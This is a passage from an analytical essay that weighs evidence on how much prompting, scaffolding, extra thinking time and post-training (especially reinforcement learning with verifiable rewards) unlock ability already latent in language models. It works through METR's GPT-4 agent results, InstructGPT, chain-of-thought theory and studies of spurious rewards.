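Because each gain is a ratio, independent gains would multiply. Worked examples (26), chain of thought (9), a verifier (26) and tools (20) would together give a factor of about 120,000, or five orders of magnitude. This is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques brings strongly diminishing returns, since the product of the individual gains quickly becomes implausible, but they found too few studies that measured techniques both separately and together to test this.

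AlphaCode is a system for solving programming problems. Its developers added six improvements, one after another, to a model with about a billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six additions lowered it slightly. The results before and after the first addition would, on their own, have suggested that the improvements were worthless.

Two techniques can also serve the same purpose. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on problems about sellers choosing where to locate in a market. A scaffold that imposed step-by-step reasoning made a reasoning model perform worse, apparently because the model already reasoned that way.

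This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison of the three sources of progress. At half an order of magnitude a year, computation alone would grow 100-fold in four years. A typical technique in the survey improves results on a suitable test by about as much as perhaps a tenfold increase in computation would. To match the other sources, unhobbling would need several such gains that combine well and apply to the same broad range of work.

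### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Aschenbrenner's other main piece of evidence is a set of success rates, which don't need to be converted into training computation. METR published them in March 2024 for agents built on different versions of GPT-4, all from the same base model. The 195 tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, cloning a simple game and answering difficult science questions with web access. Question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the total weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

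METR first compared models using the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 30%. OpenAI's post-training accounts for that difference.

METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three stages, for a total of four scaffolds:

- The second scaffold used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
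- The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning.
- The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings.

Success reached 38% with the fourth scaffold. Both the 30% and the 38% had a margin of error of six points, and METR reported that the difference between them was not statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement or with a fairly large one.

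So training accounted for about three quarters of the rise from 5% to 38%. METR compared the effect of OpenAI's post-training with the effect of switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold. It tentatively concluded that dramatic further gains are hard to get from a model already trained competently for this kind of work.

*Situational Awareness* describes the same results as a rise from 5% for the base model to 20% for GPT-4 at release, and then to nearly 40% through "better posttraining, tools, and agent scaffolding". Aschenbrenner's definition of unhobbling includes post-training, so he could fairly count the whole rise. But the list combines a large effect from post-training with a small, uncertain one from tools and scaffolding. Ten of the last eighteen points also came from OpenAI's training, which brought the model to 30% in the simplest scaffold. The experiment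 gives little support to the idea that tools and scaffolds had already released much ability, though he expected them to do so in the following years.

The experiment also cannot show what the training did. A base model can fail because it cannot solve the problem, or because it stops behaving like an agent before it reaches the hard part. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought that more work might raise the 5%. If better prompts had raised it to 20%, much of the apparent effect of training would have come from getting the model to attempt the task.

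Other features of the design bias the estimates in both directions. METR included some families of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one of them, which may exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left several obvious techniques untried, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a scaffold can also lower a model's performance.

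### A small model that people preferred

The largest multiple in Aschenbrenner's argument comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

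Aschenbrenner wrote that the small model was equivalent to one more than 100 times larger "in terms of human rater preference". The training had optimised the model for human preference, so Davidson and colleagues called this measure overly optimistic. They put the gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on three other language tests, but found no gain on many other tests. A model with the general ability of one 100 times its size should have improved on nearly all the tests.

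The size of the gain also depends on the kinds of request tested. Nearly half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing and another tenth for brainstorming, where tone and relevance matter a lot. The training made GPT-3 worse on some tests of reading comprehension and of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in further training on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

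Other results from the same work do suggest that training released ability the model already had. People preferred the full-size InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% once GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt, so the examples recovered part of the difference without any training. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its further training. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. The training apparently made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use, as Aschenbrenner claimed, but the factor of 100 does not measure how much ability had been hidden.

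### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

These results are for models that are now several generations old. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The paper fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining computation for OpenAI's models, then used it to find the computation that corresponded to the score of the reasoning model o1. It compared that figure with the estimated pretraining computation of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about ninefold on a set of difficult science questions. Across three mathematics and science tests and several pairs of models, gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

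Users could switch off the long reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the effects of the reasoning training and the extra thinking could be separated. The two contributed about equally to the gains. This estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the previous model with reasoning training added, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

The gains were broader than those of most techniques in the 2023 survey. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. The exceptions included writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, and reasoning training works best on such tasks, so the gains may be less broad across office work than across benchmarks.

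Post-training also uses more computation than it once did. Epoch AI thought that the early reasoning models had most likely taken up to 20% more training computation than their predecessors, compared with typically under 1% in the 2023 survey. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a dated list of its research, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. As post-training grows, it becomes harder to describe as a small step that merely removes a constraint.

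Aschenbrenner estimated how much pretraining extra thinking time could be worth. In the Hex experiments, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace about one order of magnitude of training. He suggested that, at a similar rate, four orders of magnitude more thinking might be worth about three of pretraining, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The Claude figures allow a crude check. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. At the Hex rate, that would have been worth 7 to 12 times more training computation. If the total gain was a factor of about 10 and thinking contributed half of it on a log scale, thinking was worth a factor of only about 3. This estimate is too uncertain to refute his forecast, but it suggests a less favourable rate for language models than in Hex.

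Other attempts at forecasting have had little data to use. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a trend over time. It called its estimates very rough and concluded that better forecasts would need experiments on how the techniques combine. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* listed only three estimates for post-training: the 2023 survey, Epoch's own tenfold figure for reasoning models, and an informal figure of threefold a year that Anthropic gave without reasoning. Developers publish too little about their post-training computation for outsiders to work out a reliable rate.

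The same essay points out that the value of a technique can change with scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of training computation and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that level. These experiments concerned pretraining, but Epoch AI considers it plausible that human feedback and reasoning training would have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. A gain measured on GPT-3 may therefore be a poor guide to the gain from the same technique today.

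Controlled experiments could remove some of this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* implemented several pretraining improvements in a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, then measured how much extra computation the model would need to reach the same prediction error without them. A similar study of post-training would need to test techniques separately and in combination, on models of several sizes and on tasks chosen in advance.

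Broader measures of progress are consistent with large gains. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. But base models, training data and spending also changed in the same period, so the index cannot show how much of the acceleration came from post-training.

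## Does more time to think reveal ability or add computation?

A user can give a language model more time to think by letting it write more before it answers. This does not change the model's weights, so new training cannot explain the resulting improvement. Either the model already had the ability, or the writing supplied computation it lacked. How writing could supply computation depends on how a transformer produces a single token.

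### Why writing adds steps

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then processes each list. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the next token.

Each layer processes all token positions at the same time, so a longer question adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. A model with 50 layers performs 50 consecutive rounds of processing before it produces the first token of its answer, however hard the question is.

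Suppose someone gives a model a list of 200 swaps of five cups and asks for the final order. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. To answer at once, the model needs a shortcut that combines many swaps in each layer. If it can write down the order of the cups after every swap, that text becomes input to the first layer, and the model only has to apply one more swap to the latest order.

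The written text serves as memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for each new token. A 50-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 50,000 rounds of computation in sequence. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth", proportional to the length of the written solution.

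### What the theorems prove

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theoretical results on what a transformer could compute if it had the best possible weights. Under realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that a circuit of simple logic gates could solve with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows.

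Feng and colleagues applied this to two school mathematics tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, some problems are too long for the model to answer directly, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. When the model writes out its working, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, at any length. Answering directly is difficult because the calculation, though modest in total, is hard to split into parts that run at the same time.

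The number of written steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared it with the length of the input, n:

- If the steps grow only with the logarithm of n, they add little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps.
- If they grow in proportion to n, the model can follow any process that reads its input in order and keeps track of a fixed number of states, such as the arrangement of the cups.
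- If they may grow as any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. Intuitively, each written token can record the output of one gate.

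The claims that direct answers must fail rest on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The claims also concern inputs of unbounded length, so we can't use them to predict whether a particular model will fail at 200 swaps or at 20,000. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

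Small experiments agree with the theory. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on step-by-step solutions solved the tasks and also did well on longer problems than those in their training data. Because the researchers taught these models the steps, the results confirm that the extra computation is useful, but they don't show that an ordinary language model can already use it.

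### Ability or computation?

The prompting experiments that inspired Aschenbrenner provide that missing evidence. In 2022, Wei and colleagues added worked examples with intermediate steps to prompts, and models became much better at arithmetic and reasoning. The examples could have taught the models the method, but Kojima and colleagues left them out and only told the model "let's think step by step", which also helped. Li and colleagues cite further experiments in which examples with incorrect steps still improved results.

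This is the best argument that time to think reveals ability the model already has. The phrase fits almost any problem and doesn't explain how to solve one, so the method must have come from the weights. The theorems are consistent with this because they require suitable weights as well as written steps, and a network with random weights could write many steps without solving anything.

A more sceptical view is that the steps come from pretraining but may not amount to reasoning. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that the instruction constrains the model to imitate sequences of reasoning it has seen. If so, the model should do worse when a problem needs an unfamiliar sequence. The argument is theoretical, and it differs from Aschenbrenner's on how general the released ability is.

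The case for supplied computation starts from the same theorems. If no set of weights could produce the answer in a single pass, it is misleading to say that the model already had the answer and only needed a way to express it. In September 2026, the forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer with no written thinking. The testers then appended a meaningless count, "1, 2, 3" and so on, to each question, which added computation without adding any reasoning in words.

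Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, from 77%, when testers gave it a count of 500 numbers. The numbers were unrelated to the problem, and the model could not use them to record results because the testers had written them. They only gave the model's layers more positions to work in. On most other tests the effect was small or indistinguishable from zero, and on one the score fell, so computation alone seems to help much less than computation that follows a written plan.

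The written words may not be essential either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token. In theory, such a model can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. But it has to be built for this, whereas an ordinary model can write a chain of thought without being rebuilt.

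The two readings are more compatible than they seem. As in the long multiplication example, the model provides the procedure, and the writing provides memory and sequential steps. We normally say that a person who multiplies long numbers on paper can multiply, and by that standard Aschenbrenner was right to speak of an existing ability. But the constraint is harder to separate from the ability than his mathematician example suggests, because removing it requires more computation on every problem. Extra time should also help only where the model has a procedure that can use it.

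Better models have less need to write out their reasoning. In the tests of Astra, the testers estimated how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. The figure was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and between 8 minutes and an hour for Astra. The estimate for Astra is rough because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the tests, so the testers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume it would score zero on them.

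Individual scores are more reliable. Without written thinking, Astra answered 89% of a set of difficult science questions, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, and followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. It solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku with arithmetic. Such puzzles usually take many dependent steps, so written thinking can still help a lot with them.

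### Which tasks benefit

In 2024, chain of thought helped mainly with symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average rose only from 56.1% with direct answers to 56.8% with chain of thought.

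Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, with little or no gain on common sense, reading comprehension or language understanding. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, in which the model turns a word problem into equations, from execution, in which it solves them. Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, and handing the equations to a separate solver program worked better still. This fits the theory, since intermediate results accumulate during execution. But it counts against the claim of generality, because much office work depends on judgement and has no equations to solve.

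Those results came from prompting 2024 models, and researchers have since tested a wider range of tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models far larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks, with limits from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, command-line work and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Scores on the other benchmarks rose less. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones.

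The larger budgets covered more than thinking. The models could run code on most of the benchmarks, and they could submit answers repeatedly on all five in the main experiment. Humanity's Last Exam comes closest to a test of thinking alone, because the models had no tools there. They could reason for up to 16,000 tokens per call, which is reportedly where accuracy on this exam peaks, so any gains beyond that had to come from returning to the question and trying again.

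In the main experiment, which left out the two cybersecurity benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues ran each task both with and without telling the model how its answer had scored. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a software benchmark. It gives the model outside information, since a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. An employee writing a report can rarely ask someone who already knows the right answer.

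More time can also lower performance, according to earlier studies cited by McFadyen and colleagues. They ended a run of their own when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. They warn, however, that performance may level off because of a time limit or poor handling of context. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

### Many attempts

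Instead of thinking for longer, a model can start afresh several times. Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 50 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But this formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose the 5% is an average over a test in which the model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With 50 attempts per problem, the model will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the rest, so pass@50 is about 50%.

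The 92% chance helps only someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run tests on 50 versions of a program and keep one that passes. Without tests, a programmer who picks a version at random is back to a 5% chance of success. A majority vote doesn't help either if the model makes the same mistake in 20 of the 50 attempts.

Even a fairly good check loses much of the benefit. On average, 100 attempts produce 5 correct answers and 95 incorrect ones. If a check accepts every correct answer and 10% of incorrect ones, it accepts 5 correct answers and 9.5 incorrect ones on average, so only about a third of the answers it accepts are correct.

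For the same reason, a high pass@k is poor evidence of hidden ability. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The measure is more informative for tasks where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, such as writing a long proof or a working program, because even a rare success shows that the model can produce the whole solution.

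McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several separate attempts worked best on medical and expert questions. It worked worst on tasks where the model changes files or other parts of a lasting environment, presumably because starting over discards useful progress.

### From minutes to months

Aschenbrenner's "test-time compute overhang" depended on long stretches of coherent work. He treated tokens as words of inner monologue and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. This gave him a scale from GPT-4's position in 2024 up to the remote worker:

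| Tokens of thought | Equivalent human effort | Increase in thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | Where he placed ChatGPT in 2024 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

To estimate how much training the last row would be equivalent to, Aschenbrenner used a ratio from research on the board game Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search, so one order of magnitude of training matched about 1.2 of search. Aschenbrenner used this ratio to estimate that four orders of magnitude more thinking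 might be equivalent to about three more of training.

Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 positions, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, so the experiment did not cover a range that wide. Each model's performance also followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, and more search helped little near the top. Beyond that point, no amount of search would make up for less training.

Hex is also unusually well suited to search. The program has the exact rules, so it can simulate where each move leads, and every game ends in a clear win. A model planning a project for a company has no such simulator. Feedback was important in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, which suggests that this difference matters.

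Jones was surprised by how easily search could replace training. He suggested that this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. If so, extra thinking is worthwhile for a single very hard problem but less so for routine work, where the search has to be repeated for every task.

Early results from language models had a similar shape to the middle of the Hex curves. According to the forum post *Scaling inference*, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation it spent thinking. If each tenfold increase added 10 points, going from 40% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computation per problem. The line must eventually flatten, because the score cannot pass 100%.

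To compare the gains on this curve with those from training, we would also need to know how many points a tenfold increase in training adds. The best available substitute is the rough estimate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where using 10 to 20 times as many tokens helped about as much as tripling the training. At that rate, matching a tenfold increase in training takes between 2 and 2.6 orders of magnitude more thinking, about twice as many as in Hex. Aschenbrenner's four orders of magnitude of thinking would then match 1.5 to 2 orders of training instead of 3. This is still a 30- to 100-fold gain, but well short of the thousandfold gain he suggested, and it assumes that the rate holds far beyond the measured range.

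He was right that models would learn to use far more than a few hundred tokens. The budgets that McFadyen and colleagues used exceed his last row, but the two are hard to compare because the McFadyen totals include everything a model reads as well as what it writes. An agent that rereads a long history at every step can use millions of tokens with little new thought. The models they tested had also been trained extensively in reasoning, so their success does not show that GPT-4 could have done the same if given more time.

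## Does post-training draw out what the base model had, or teach it something new?

The models that make good use of millions of tokens have all had extensive post-training. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on most of the gain from that training coming from abilities the base model already had, with only a few skills added.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A strong version of this view is older than reasoning models. In 2023, the paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

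Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a lot, but denies that the change is superficial. Models trained this way did well on a narrow set of chat evaluations, but those gains did not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, can get a base model to write long chains of thought and raise its scores on many other reasoning tests.

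The essay still defends a broader elicitation view, in which post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour from the base model. As evidence, it notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve mathematics more than supervised training on millions of examples. But the number of problems is a poor measure of how much a model learns, because the model attempts each one many times and learns from each attempt. AlphaGo became superhuman by learning from the results of its own games.

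### How training on checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, each round has five steps:

1. The developer picks a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several solutions, each with its own chain of thought.
3. The program gives a correct solution 1 point and an incorrect one 0, usually without looking at the reasoning.
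4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
5. It changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more likely and those in below-average solutions become less likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the experiments below, scales each comparison by the spread of the scores:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the score of solution i, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a weight of about +1.7, and each incorrect one about −0.6.

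If all eight solutions fail, every weight is zero. The model then learns nothing from the reward on that problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all eight solutions will fail more than 99% of the time.

The method therefore seems limited, since a model can learn only from solutions it already finds occasionally. But the limit can shift, because practice on easier problems changes the same weights the model uses on harder ones, so it may later solve problems it couldn't solve at the start.

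### Evidence that training draws ability out

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this ceiling by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. They tested mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion.

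The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of those problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

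Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model could not solve on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results however many attempts the model was given. They concluded that a stronger model can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas RLVR as researchers then practised it made existing ones more reliable.

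If training mainly draws out existing ability, the content of the training should matter less. Two results from 2025 seemed to confirm this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reduced the training set to a single problem. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared that method with others on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Training on one problem raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 26 points, compared with 29.1 points for ordinary training with correct answers.

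Shao and colleagues then made the reward uninformative. Random rewards still added 21.4 points, and rewarding incorrect answers added 24.1. Rewarding any solution that put its answer in the requested format added 13.8. Random rewards cannot teach a model algebra, so whatever produced those gains must already have been in the model.

The result did not hold for other model families. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task, which suggests that the effect depends on the match between model and task as well as on the model family.

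Researchers disagree about what the random rewards released:

- *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a limit that GRPO places on each change in a token's probability. Because the limit is proportional, it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Random updates can therefore strengthen habits the model already favours, such as reasoning in the form of computer code.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that such training activates memorised shortcuts.
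- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and rejects contamination as the explanation for its own results.

If the contamination account is right, training released memories of the test rather than mathematical ability. The starting scores may also have understated what the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, found a "spurious prompt" that gained 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt on MATH-500. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claims of better reasoning should at least require higher scores than worked examples or chain-of-thought prompting can achieve without training. The experiments show that some training gains come from existing behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how much unused ability an ordinary base model has.

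In 2025, Karan and Du took a more direct approach by leaving the weights alone and changing how they sampled from the base model. Their method, power sampling, favours complete solutions to which the model already assigns high probability. If one solution is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the first 16 times as probable as the second. They reported results close to those of GRPO on MATH-500.

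*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from power sampling. It raised the MATH-500 score of the base model Qwen3-4B from 71.1% to 73.5%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement and produced more repetitive and unfinished answers, so a better sampler might do more. For these models, though, simply favouring likely solutions did not reproduce the effect of training.

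### Learning when to reason

Venhoff and colleagues argued in 2025 that base models already know how to reason and that training teaches them when to reason. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), that team found patterns associated with reasoning in base models' internal signals before any RLVR. Bangera and Gupta followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints of training on school mathematics. They planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from its internal signals.

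The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, so training did not seem to give the model a clearer internal representation of errors. But there was little improvement to explain, since the model's first-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, so there was no sign of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had reported.

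Zhang and colleagues tested the idea that training teaches a model when to reason. They had a base model write solutions, but whenever its most likely next token differed from that of the model trained from it, they used the trained model's token. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, with the trained model supplying only about 4% of the combination's tokens.

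Much of the difference came from the first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement recovered only a small part of this gain, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" also worked less well than the replacements.

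This is close to a test of Aschenbrenner's suggestion to Patel that models might need to learn only a few extra tokens. The small number of changes supports him, since the base model could do most of the reasoning once a few choices had been made for it. But the base model would not have made those choices itself. A chess player who takes a grandmaster's advice on two moves out of 50 may win many more games without having had the grandmaster's judgement all along. Training seems to have taught the model a small but important skill that let it use much of the ability it already had.

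### Evidence that training builds new abilities

Lucky guesses can inflate these comparisons. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems that they could judge clearly, and the trained model did no better.

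They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests, so lucky guesses cannot explain the whole result. But the manual checks covered few problems, and Cai and colleagues cite other work that found more benefit from RLVR when researchers graded the reasoning as well as the answer.

Other research has looked for problems that a model can solve only after post-training. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer reinforcement learning could let models solve problems that base models failed even with extensive sampling. However, nobody can check everything in an ordinary language model's pretraining data, so a solution that looks new may have been in that data.

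Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of rules for replacing symbols. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model practised single replacements in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens.

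On the harder problems, making one replacement at a time took too many tokens. The pretrained model solved none of the test problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. The trained model had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", and it reused them on other problems.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and a set of logic circuits. They used 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty, and the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved such problems in 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 test circuits, the trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut that it had neither seen nor needed in training.

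This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can combine simpler skills into new procedures. But much of the difficulty came from the token limit. The starting model might have solved the same problems if it had been allowed to write more, so the experiment does not show that it lacked the ability to solve them.

*KARL* (2026) claims a similar expansion for agents. The trained model did better at every number of attempts and solved some problems that the starting model had failed 16 times. However, 16 failures are weak evidence that the starting model couldn't solve a problem, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails 16 times in a row about 44% of the time.

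### What the starting model needs

The two sides disagree partly because they use "new" differently. With unlimited attempts, even a program that picks words at random would eventually write any given solution, so saying that a solution was already in the model means little without a limit on attempts.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 95% raises the rate on the whole problem to about 36%. Before training, the model could do every step but would almost never complete the whole solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for this kind of account, in which better performance on solvable subtasks creates reasoning paths that the base model did not have.

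Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how much the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a model has already learned. The problems used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 47215 gives 72154 and then 02154. Three small models practised different combinations of these skills, then all received the same reinforcement learning on problems with two to four operations.

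The table gives first-attempt accuracy on combined problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Earlier practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
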